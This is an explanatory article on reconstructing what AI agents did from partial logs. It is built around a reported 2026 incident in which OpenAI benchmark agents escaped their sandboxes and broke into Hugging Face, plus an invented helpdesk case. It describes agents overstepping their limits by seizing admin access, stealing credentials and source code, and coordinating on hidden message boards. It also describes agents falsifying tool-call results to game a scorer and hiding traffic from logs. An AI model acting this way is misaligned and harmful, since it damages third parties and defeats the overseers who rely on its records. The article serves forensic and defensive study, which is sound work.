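# Reconstructing what an AI agent did from incomplete logs and known limits

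## The question after an agent incident, and two cases

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. When an agent does damage, or someone suspects it has, investigators have to work out what it did. Much of that work is ordinary digital forensics, the reconstruction of events on computers from the traces they leave. Agents complicate it because they act fast, sometimes in large numbers, and often across several companies' systems. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they go, which human intruders rarely do, and somebody may have kept that record.

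The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, passes it inputs, carries out the commands it outputs and returns the results. A *tool call* is a request from the model to a tool. The harness usually writes the main log of a run, the *transcript*, which contains the inputs, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. An *action* is something the agent did that changed a system or sent data out. A single tool call may lead to no actions or several hundred.

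Other components keep records too. A database may log its queries, a firewall may log the traffic that crosses it, and a billing system may log billable use. Each such record is a *witness log*. It comes from one component, and investigators treat it like the statement of one witness, who may have missed things. The *end state* is the state of the affected systems afterwards, including their files, database rows and sent mail. It exists even if nobody logged anything, though later work on the same systems can overwrite it.

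### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As of September, this was the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI had identified, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no direct internet access.

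According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, there had been warnings since May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out the package store, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders closed that route, and the tests resumed on July 7.

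By July 8 agents had reached the public internet again through another flaw in the package store. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and passed them to the others. On July 11 agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face production server, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters (groups of servers that work as one). By the time Hugging Face cut them off on July 13, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

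Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through its AI-assisted monitoring, and disclosed it publicly on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's internal systems raised the alarm at OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that it was probably looking at the same incident only on July 20, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. It said so publicly on July 21.

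The published account of the attack's scale changed as more records became available. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by one "autonomous AI agent system" over a single weekend, with more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published eleven days later, covered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13 and still attributed them to "the agent" in the singular. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) added the number of agents on August 26. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised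 message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

METR worked from about 285 transcripts on its first two visits. For the third, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, and METR substantially revised its report. OpenAI's description of the models also changed. In its first statement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to that prototype.

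These numbers count different things, and none of them measures damage. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's findings, reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed and achieved nothing.

### Why the record is partial

METR had unusually good access, but its record was still incomplete. Most of its transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was container resets, which returned a sandbox to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of the transcript. An unknown share of transcripts broke off early. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing available, so METR had to estimate them. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had falsified. METR estimated that its record covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity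 on the message board, but that figure excludes the work they did elsewhere, which was a large part of the total.

Hugging Face was missing different records. It had logs from its own platform, but the agents had directed the attack from a rented machine that belonged to neither company. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and used them to build its timeline of 17,600 actions. That count is a minimum because it leaves out actions recorded only in an OpenAI transcript or on another company's server.

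Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by independent researchers on September 25, draws on more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had stored through a public link-shortening service. The links had stayed online for over two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces were duplicates of code it had already found, so the discovery did not overturn its account, but it had not known about the list of links. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents a discovery from three weeks earlier, about 18,000 posts that agents calling themselves OpenAI's had left on a small German wiki run by volunteers. These agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. An investigator who had asked only the developer and the victim for logs would have missed both collections.

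Even in a complete transcript, one entry can stand for a great deal of activity. According to OpenAI, on July 11 an agent wrote a small control program and started it on Hugging Face's servers. Every five seconds the program checked for new commands, ran them and sent back the output. The tool call that launched the program is a single entry in the transcript, but the commands that followed ran on Hugging Face's servers for as long as the program kept going. That evening a second agent, which had never accessed the servers itself, read four of the result files. Its transcript would contain stolen data, and a hasty reader could conclude that the second agent had stolen it.

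### Three verdicts on what happened, and the separate question of why

When part of the record is missing, an investigator can still ask whether the remaining evidence requires, allows or excludes each suspected action. A *history* is a complete sequence of actions that the agent might have taken. An action is *established* if it occurs in every history that fits the evidence, *possible* if it occurs in some but not all of them, and *ruled out* if it occurs in none.

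A history has to fit the limits on the agent's access, time, computing power and abilities, as well as the logs. If a history has the agent sending more data than the connection could carry, the investigator can discard it without any log of what the agent sent.

Each further record or limit can only remove histories from the list. Actions already established or ruled out therefore stay that way as evidence comes in, unless a record or limit behind the verdict turns out to be wrong. A possible action may later be established or ruled out. An action counts as possible whether it occurs in nearly all the remaining histories or in a single far-fetched one.

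Published findings often blur these verdicts. In one sentence of its July 16 notice, Hugging Face wrote that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with its public models and datasets, and that its published software was "verified clean". It thus claimed to have ruled out tampering with the software, but tampering with the models and datasets remains possible until someone shows that it would have left a trace in the records Hugging Face checked. OpenAI's report similarly combines an established action with a possible one. The company confirmed that agents had planted an altered software image under a trusted name in its package store. It found no evidence that any other test run had loaded the image, but on that wording alone, another run may have done so.

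In the Hugging Face case, the explanation of why the agent acted changed, while the main facts of what it did stood. Hugging Face said in July that the agent wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, but labeled this an inference. OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had found a way to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the message board, but they worried that the scorer might read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

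Motives inferred from actions alone are weaker still. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His evidence was that it had made every destructive request to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the effect. The intention is a guess from the recorded mode, because an agent that habitually tested commands first would have left the same trace.

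Written reasoning is better evidence of motive, but METR had more text than its investigators could read. It gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and warned that the resulting account of the agents' reasoning might be too charitable.

### An invented case: the helpdesk agent

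The real incident is far too large to work through by hand, so the following case is an invented one that is small enough to check on paper.

A company runs an AI agent on its helpdesk overnight. One morning the staff find that the agent's transcript has a gap from 02:10 to 02:50. At 02:31, a file of customer records appeared on a public website. The company's database holds 200,000 customer records of 2 KB each, or 400 MB. The agent can read a configuration file that contains a database password, and a nightly backup job uses the same password. Four pieces of evidence survive.

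| Evidence | Content | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's bill | 90,000 output tokens in the gap (tokens are the word fragments in which a model writes) | What the model wrote, and how much of it was tool calls |
| The firewall's count of data sent out | 12 MB in the gap | Which program sent the data, where it went and what it contained |
| The end state | The published file, and the company's systems as the staff found them | Who or what brought the systems into that state |
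| The backup job's log | The job started at 02:40 | Whether anything else used the shared password |

The most obvious explanation is that the agent read the password, logged in to the database, copied customer records and put them on the public site by 02:31. Investigators need to judge each of these steps separately, along with some actions this explanation leaves out. For example, the agent may have copied many more records than it published, or changed some of them.

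If the bill is right, the model was producing text during the gap. The file went up at 02:31, but no evidence yet connects the two. An outsider who had obtained the records weeks earlier may have happened to post them that night, while the agent was answering tickets. Or someone inside the company may have used the shared password. The backup job had access to all the records, but its log shows that it started nine minutes after the file appeared. That is evidence against it being the source, provided that its clock and the website's clock agree.

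## Collecting the records and judging which to trust

On the morning after the helpdesk incident, the company may still hold more than the four pieces of evidence that eventually survive, but some of it could be gone within hours. Investigators therefore collect records in order of how soon they will disappear, and decide afterwards how much to trust each one.

A long-standing rule in digital forensics is to copy memory before disks and disks before archives. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adapted this rule to AI systems and proposed nine layers, starting with the shortest-lived. The first is the memory of the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite. The second is the context window, the full text the model was working from at a given step, which is usually lost when the request ends unless it is logged.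 Network traffic in transit is third, and the host machine's memory is fourth. Logs are fifth, followed by the document stores an agent searches, its saved traces and memory, the model itself and the training data.

The first three layers are usually unavailable unless someone turned on recording before the incident. Most investigators therefore start with the logs, and the time they have to copy them depends on the deletion rule someone chose. Some logs are kept for a day and others for six years, so a list of deletion dates is a better guide to what to copy first than the nine layers are.

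### Deletion deadlines

Model providers often keep a second copy of what an agent read and wrote. The table gives the terms published by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *API and data retention* as of November 2026, and the retention period in Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Provider | Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Files in a hosted container (a temporary computer on which an agent runs code) | Until the container expires |
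| OpenAI | Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Conversations and threads stored on its servers | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs of its "Covered Models", which include Claude Fable 5.2 | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Data in code-execution containers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes them |
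| Google | Prompts, context and outputs of the Gemini API | 55 days |

By default, Anthropic does not keep conversations with its other models. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, it promises business customers that it will delete them within 30 days. Deletion can happen sooner, so an investigator who asks on day 29 may find nothing. Anthropic can keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years.

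Some customers also have a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses. Such an agreement would explain why the helpdesk company's investigators have a bill for 90,000 tokens but not the tokens themselves. Asking the provider for records is still worthwhile, because flagged content is an exception and Anthropic does not normally offer zero retention for Covered Models. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the request needs to go to the cloud provider, which holds the retained data. Google keeps prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days.

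The customer may hold copies without knowing it. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, Gemini keeps logs that belong to the developer. This logging is on by default for one interface, and for another in projects created since October 26, 2026, but a project owner can switch it off. For some organizations, Anthropic stores transcripts from its coding tool Claude Code for six years by default. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for only 30 days and advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously.

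Before copying anything, an investigator should make sure that nobody changes the retention settings. As soon as an administrator saves a shorter retention period, Anthropic schedules everything older than the new limit for permanent deletion. An administrator trying to clean up after an incident could unintentionally destroy the best evidence of it.

The law does not yet help much. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers have deferred the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rules also do not specify that logs must cover tool calls or changes to an agent's memory.

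### Copying without changing

Investigators work on copies and leave the originals alone. For each copy they compute a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. They also record who has handled the copy and when. For anything that keeps changing, such as a document store or an agent's memory, they need a snapshot from a known time.

Records are harder to collect from an agent that is still running, because shutting down its machine clears the memory, and deleting its container usually loses the files as well. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, investigators can disconnect the machine from the network, pause it, and save its memory and disk. They should do this before asking the agent what happened, because the question and the answer go into its transcript and may lead it to rewrite its notes.

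Even an exact copy of a record can mislead if the record was altered before it was copied, so an earlier copy leaves less room for doubt. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran it, so they could have altered the board first. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much, because it had seen agents try to delete messages and fail, but it could not rule this out.

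### The kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | Could the agent alter it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness | Yes, if it can reach the harness or the stored file | What a script did after the call that started it, and anything lost in a reset |
| Model provider's copy | The provider | Only by breaking into the provider | What the commands did once they ran |
| Gateway log | A relay between the agent and its model or tools | Only with control of the relay | Traffic that took another route |
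| Network log | A firewall or router | Only with control of the device | Usually the content of encrypted traffic and the program that sent it |
| Identity and cloud logs | The login service and the cloud provider | Sometimes, if it has administrator rights | Who was using a shared password, and often which data they read |
| Billing | The provider's metering system | Not directly, though its activity adds to the total | Content and purpose |
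| End state | Whatever last changed each system | Yes | Reading, copying and changes that someone later reversed |
| Third parties' logs | Other companies | Only by breaking into them | Anything those companies do not log, and often who was behind a connection |
| The agent's memory and configuration files | The agent, its users and its software | Often | Earlier versions, and the author of each edit |

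*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the log kept by the company running the agent is better for seeing how a tool affected the agent's behavior, while the tool provider's log is better for seeing what the tool did. In the helpdesk case, a harness log might show that the agent requested a database query, but if the harness failed before recording the answer, only the database's own log could show how many rows came back.

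### What one agent leaves on a disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) tested how much of this an investigator can recover from a real installation. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run shell commands, control a browser and send email. The researchers installed it on a virtual Linux machine, had it perform a series of actions and copied the disk after each one. They compared successive copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted. They also read the source code to find out where the program stores its data.

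The traces an OpenClaw agent leaves can be sorted into five classes: reasoning, identity and configuration, stored knowledge, communication, and actions. The session transcript is the richest source and contains evidence on all five. It records each tool call with its arguments and an identifier that links the call to its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the file still exists. Backups of the configuration file give a rough history of the agent's settings. Because the transcript also includes what the agent read from and wrote to its own files, investigators can often recover earlier versions of those files, though not edits made outside the agent.

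Some of these records are easy to misread. OpenClaw can start subagents to handle part of a task. In a subagent's transcript, the instructions appear under the label "user", although the main agent wrote them, so a hasty reader could blame a person for them.

OpenClaw also keeps runtime logs, but at startup it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts the agent may delete the logs of the incident. These logs record the start and end of each tool call, with the same identifiers as the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the two, since a call that is in the logs but missing from the transcript may be a sign of tampering. This check is possible only while the logs exist, and an agent with unrestricted access to the machine could edit both files because they are stored there.

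The study examined only data on disk from one operating system, not memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces survive. OpenClaw does not save the context window, so investigators can only approximate the model's input at a given time. Many model providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so transcripts from those providers contain only the summary.

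The same request did not always leave the same traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks, so a missing scheduled job is weak evidence that nobody asked for a reminder. Configuration files and folder layouts were the same from run to run, so a missing configuration file or folder is more informative.

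### How much access the investigator has

Gruber and Hilgert had full access to the machine, which few investigators have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, an investigator has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data. Grey-box access covers the logs, prompts and tool-call records of a deployed system, but not the model inside it. With black-box access, an investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

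Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behavior to poisoned training examples. The firm, which has grey-box access, can show that a suspicious document in its document store does not reproduce the behavior by itself, but it cannot look inside the model. The regulator can establish only that the assistant behaves harmfully, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version and settings produced a given output. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

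They present their process as a first framework that nobody has yet tried on a body of real cases. The process ranks investigators mainly by their access to the model, which matters more for explaining why an agent acted than for establishing what it did. Hugging Face had no access to the models that attacked it, but it held logs of its own servers that OpenAI's transcripts could not replace. METR had the agents' full written reasoning but could not run the research prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

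Most investigators will have to ask someone else for part of the record. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what to ask for:

- Activity logs, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component of the agent, with timestamps and session identifiers. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's requests, outside text such as web pages, and the model's reasoning.
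- Documentation of the system and access to it, including the exact model version, the settings that affect randomness, and a log of recent changes. To re-run the incident, investigators may also need the harness code and the model itself.
- Information about the tools, including what the agent tried to do with each one, what came back, and the tool's state before and after. They also want to know how the agent got access, since it might have used a user's password, the developer's credentials or an account it had created itself.

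Developers would put some of this in an incident report and share the sensitive parts only with investigators who ask. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, would also record which identity the agent used for each tool call and who delegated the task to it. In the helpdesk case, the recorded identities would show whether the agent had used the backup job's password.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, to show what happens without such records. Researchers had found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Nobody could tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a request from its user or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway, and the two failures need different fixes.

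### Unaltered is not the same as complete

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. It doesn't show whether the file was changed before then, or whether every event was recorded in it. The helpdesk transcript could pass every integrity check and still be missing the entries from 02:10 to 02:50.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction, but most of them still had gaps, some of which came from container resets. A developer can truthfully say that it removed nothing, and an investigator who takes this to mean the record is complete will be misled. It is better to ask separately whether anyone has changed the record and what could have happened without being recorded. Protections such as hash chains, which tie each log entry to the one before, can expose later deletions, but they cannot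 restore an entry that the harness never wrote.

### When agents falsify the record

An unaltered record can also be false from the start. METR found falsified tool calls in 96 transcripts, a little over 7% of its total. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent then noted in its reasoning that the fake had worked.

METR found the 96 by having an AI classifier search all the transcripts. The classifier missed several other cases, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board, so the true number is probably higher. Every falsification METR found was a small test and easy to spot once someone looked. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, not human investigators. METR searched for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. It acknowledged that a good enough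 forgery might leave no sign in the transcript, but argued that it would have expected to see some half-successful attempts along the way. This argument is reasonable as long as the agents developed their methods within the transcripts METR had.

Some agents also considered deleting the logs inside their own sandboxes, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copy. METR saw no agent successfully change a transcript after it was stored. But its investigation stopped at July 13, and agents broke further into OpenAI's systems over the following week.

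Despite these findings, a recorded tool call is still good evidence of what the model asked for. It is weaker evidence of what the computer ran, and the recorded result may be fake. The agents' preparations were visible in their transcripts, so an investigator can often tell where a transcript becomes doubtful. After that, an action that appears only in the transcript is possible but not established until a log outside the agent's control confirms it.

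### Ranking records by independence

Investigators can rank records by what an agent would have had to break into to change them. The agent's own notes are the least trustworthy, followed by files on the machine where it works. A transcript that the harness stores elsewhere is better, and so is a log on a company system to which the agent has no login. Records held by other companies are usually the most trustworthy. The ranking depends on what the agent could reach in practice. For example, the logs of OpenAI's package store would have ranked well only until agents took over the store.

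Parts of the same record may deserve different levels of trust. METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The hosting system's record is good evidence that someone submitted the change, but the description is only the agent's own account. Copies of a record don't corroborate it. A dashboard that draws on the transcript, for example, will repeat the transcript's errors.

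In the helpdesk case, the provider's bill and the public website's 02:31 timestamp rank highest, because the agent would have had to break into another company to change either. The firewall's count comes next, if the agent could not log in to the firewall. The transcript ranks lower, and investigators do not yet know whether a crash or a deletion caused its gap. But the bill is the least informative of these records, and the transcript would have been the most informative. Investigators can use a low-ranking record to work out what may have happened, then look for traces of it in the higher-ranking ones.

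The backup job's log is harder to judge. If the job writes its log to a folder that the agent can edit, the agent could have changed the 02:40 start time. But that entry shifts suspicion from the backup job to the agent, so an agent trying to hide its actions would have had little reason to forge it.

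## Joining records into one timeline and tying actions to an agent

The helpdesk investigators now hold records from several systems, each with its own clock and way of naming events. They need to put the entries on one timeline, decide which ones describe the same event, and work out who caused each event.

### Correcting the clocks

Computer clocks drift, and some systems record local time while others record UTC, the international standard. For each source, investigators compare the clock with a reliable reference and correct the recorded times by the difference. They usually do this after the incident, when the clock may have drifted further or been reset, so they give each event a time range that allows for the remaining error.

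Suppose the helpdesk company checks the backup server later that morning and finds its clock three minutes fast. The clock may have shifted by up to two minutes since the incident, so the backup job recorded as starting at 02:40 started between 02:35 and 02:39. The public website's operator says its clock is right to within a minute, so the file went up between 02:30 and 02:32. The two intervals do not overlap, so the file was online before the backup job began. If the backup clock could have shifted by up to six minutes, the job's start would fall between 02:31 and 02:43, and it might have started before the file went up.

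The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack disagree about when the agents first ran code on the machine they used to direct it, which was hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI dates the first code they ran there to 08:30 UTC on July 9, and their first confirmed root access (full control of the machine) to 11:34. A summary of Hugging Face's timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), dates the first commands run there as root to 04:01.

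A time-zone mistake probably doesn't explain these gaps, because it would normally produce a gap of a whole number of hours, and these are about four and a half and seven and a half hours. OpenAI may have dated the earliest instance it could find. Its table lists an agent sharing, at 03:32, full instructions for breaking into that machine, which fits the earlier time. On this evidence, agents had root access by 11:34 and probably by 04:01, if the machine's clock was right.

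### Ordering events by cause

When two intervals overlap, the investigator may still be able to order the events by cause. A reply comes after its request, and a login with a stolen password comes after the theft. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport formalized this idea in 1978. In this scheme, one event comes before another if the same process did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If no chain connects them, the investigator can order them only by their clocks.

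Causal order can also be used to check the clocks. According to OpenAI, agents took a key to Hugging Face's VPN, the company's private network, at 20:18 on July 11. noze reports that they joined the network with a stolen key at 21:23. If this was the same key, Hugging Face's clock cannot have been more than 65 minutes ahead of OpenAI's. Other pairs of events could tighten this loose limit. A pair in which Hugging Face's event had to come first would limit how far its clock could have been behind.

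Some records show the order of events without timestamps. Swarm traces collected link-shortener pages that each held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link, so the researchers could reassemble a script without knowing when agents had created each page. According to noze, the agents' messages to one another carried sequence numbers, which also show their order. METR's transcripts gave the order of individual tool calls but not their times, so each call must have happened between the nearest events before and after it whose times are known.

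This reasoning fails if the investigator has misidentified the cause. For example, an agent may log in with a stolen password before the only recorded theft, because another agent had stolen the password earlier.

### Matching records of the same event

A single action can leave entries in many logs. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describes a loop the agents used to read files on Hugging Face's servers. An agent uploaded a malicious dataset configuration, and a server processed it. The software that loads datasets then read a local file and saved its contents to a second dataset, which Hugging Face's public interface served back to the agent. Someone who added up the log entries could mistake one file read for several.

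Investigators first look for identifiers the records share, such as a tool-call number, a request number, a session identifier or a file's hash. A unique identifier that appears in two logs is strong evidence that the entries containing it describe the same event. Account names and machine names are weaker evidence because many events share them. The Hugging Face agents also worked in short-lived sandboxes, so one agent's activity could appear under several machine names.

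Without a shared identifier, investigators can match records by effect, for example by linking a file that left one system to a file of the same size that arrived at another a minute later. This is a last resort, particularly with agents, because many agents may run nearly identical commands at about the same time. A false match merges two actions into one, a missed match counts one action twice, and both errors carry over into any total. Recording the reason for each match lets investigators undo the weak ones later without redoing the rest.

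### Tracing back from the damage

Once investigators have linked the records, they can work backward from the damage. Samuel King and Peter Chen automated this in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003). Their tool, BackTracker, uses a log of operating system events, such as one process (a running program) starting another, or a process reading or writing a file. It builds a graph with an arrow from each process or file to whatever it could have affected.

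The search starts from something suspicious, such as an altered file, and works backward through the log. When it reaches an event that affected an item already in the graph, it adds the event's source to the graph. It then considers only what happened to that source before the event. For example, if a program read a file at 02:20, a change to the file at 02:25 cannot have influenced that read. King and Chen tried the tool on real attacks against computers they had set up as bait, and the graphs led back to the point of entry. The logging slowed a demanding workload by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of data a day.

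The same method works by hand on OpenAI's table of events. Early on July 13, agents downloaded private source code from Hugging Face. One path back from that download looks like this:

| Time (UTC) | Step | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download the source code through Hugging Face's VPN | A machine connected to the VPN |
| July 12, 22:59 | They connect the machine at Modal to the VPN | A VPN key |
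| July 11, 20:18 | They take the VPN key from a store of secrets | Access to Hugging Face's cluster |
| July 11, 16:07 | They run their first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server | A flaw in the dataset software, and a way to upload to the platform |
| July 10, 09:41 | They find 14 user credentials that allow uploads and share them | Access to the internet |

Some links are firmer than others. OpenAI states that agents used the key from July 11 to connect the Modal machine. It also says they used exposed user credentials in the attack, but the table does not show which credential was used for the first command. A full graph would also have a second branch for the code repository key, which agents had found at 19:32 on July 11.

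Such a graph shows everything that could have influenced an event, which is usually far more than what did. If a program runs for days and reads thousands of files, the graph links each file to everything the program writes after reading it. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and agents are an extreme case because anything in the context window may affect the next action. The Hugging Face attackers shared a message board with roughly 1,200 participants. If investigators treat the board as one file, a trace from any action leads back to nearly every participant, so they need to know which messages each agent opened.

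The helpdesk company's firewall did not record destinations or program names, so a trace back from the published file stops at the first step.

### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face had to do all of this on a much larger scale. The blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its method. The main source was the partial set of agents' logs from the machine at Modal. A Modal customer ran a public service on that machine that executed submitted code for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. Hugging Face mapped the log entries to shell commands and to submissions to that service, then compared them with logs from its own platform, including its dataset-processing servers.

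The result was a list of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, which Hugging Face divided into nine phases on its replay page. On average, there are just under three actions per cluster. The list runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, though the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days of that. noze gives the daily counts:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
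|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Taking over servers and moving into the internal network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching the source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

METR's record of the message board also peaks on July 11. The two records come from different systems, so their agreement supports both, although it does not match any individual action to a message. METR could not explain why many transcripts from two batches of agents stopped at the same point early on July 12. Hugging Face's count fell by about half that day, which suggests that many of the agents really stopped rather than continuing unrecorded.

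Much of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into chunks, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. According to noze, a plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. Hatagale notes that the key turned up in the agents' own logs, where they had leaked it. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material, so the plain text search probably found less than a quarter of all the stolen secrets.

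For this work, Hugging Face first sent the attack data to leading commercial AI models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

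GLM-5.2 helped work out the encoding and build the timeline. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days and separated real damage from decoy activity. The disclosure gives no error rate for that sorting. METR, which also handed much of its analysis to AI agents, called those agents "often-unreliable". Checking a sample of entries by hand would show how far to trust the rest of such a timeline.

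Hugging Face never retrieved the Modal logs, and other evidence was also unavailable. Hatagale reports that the agents sent results in a way that avoided the usual software logs, and that they ran the VPN program with its identity held only in memory. Evidence of some of this activity may therefore exist only in network logs. Hugging Face began replacing secrets beyond those it knew the agents had taken, which was sensible because its list of taken secrets was incomplete.

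Responders also had to deal with false leads. Writing for SANS, a security training organization, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, described the logs as full of agents' monologues and scattered benchmark code. Responders could not tell that code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which made its systems safe but did not establish what every suspicious file had been for.

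### How two investigations became one

Even this timeline could not identify whose agents had attacked. OpenAI and Hugging Face made that connection with a handful of exact matches.

On July 19, OpenAI's responders were investigating an alert about their own package store, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. They found that agents had placed a file on the storage platform of a company OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single user's account, where agents had been storing credentials and attack code since July 9. The responders found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted the company on July 20.

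Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI took this as a sign of a possible connection. Some of the credentials the agents used came from public places, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. But Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package store. Chance is unlikely to explain all three matches.

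The companies did not need to align their clocks or exchange full logs to get this far. A hostname's owner may recognize it easily even when a victim does not, so exchanging such details early is worthwhile.

### Which agent and which model

Attribution can identify a particular agent, the model behind it, or its operator (the company or person running it). By July 20 the companies had identified a probable operator, but hundreds of agents and two models remained possible.

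Shared credentials make individual agents hard to tell apart. A login record identifies an account, and OpenAI had given its agents a common login for the package store. Once one agent had posted the 14 Hugging Face user credentials on the message board, any of the others could act under those users' names. Agents later stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens and used it to create valid tokens. A log entry for one of these tokens could show a real identity whose owner had done nothing.

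Network addresses have a similar problem. Much of the attack came through the machine at Modal, but Modal was not behind it and its platform was not breached. The agents had taken over a customer's service there, and that customer was also a victim.

An agent that holds a stolen key did not necessarily steal it. In the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents running a different internal model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator who found the key in their possession might have blamed them for the original theft.

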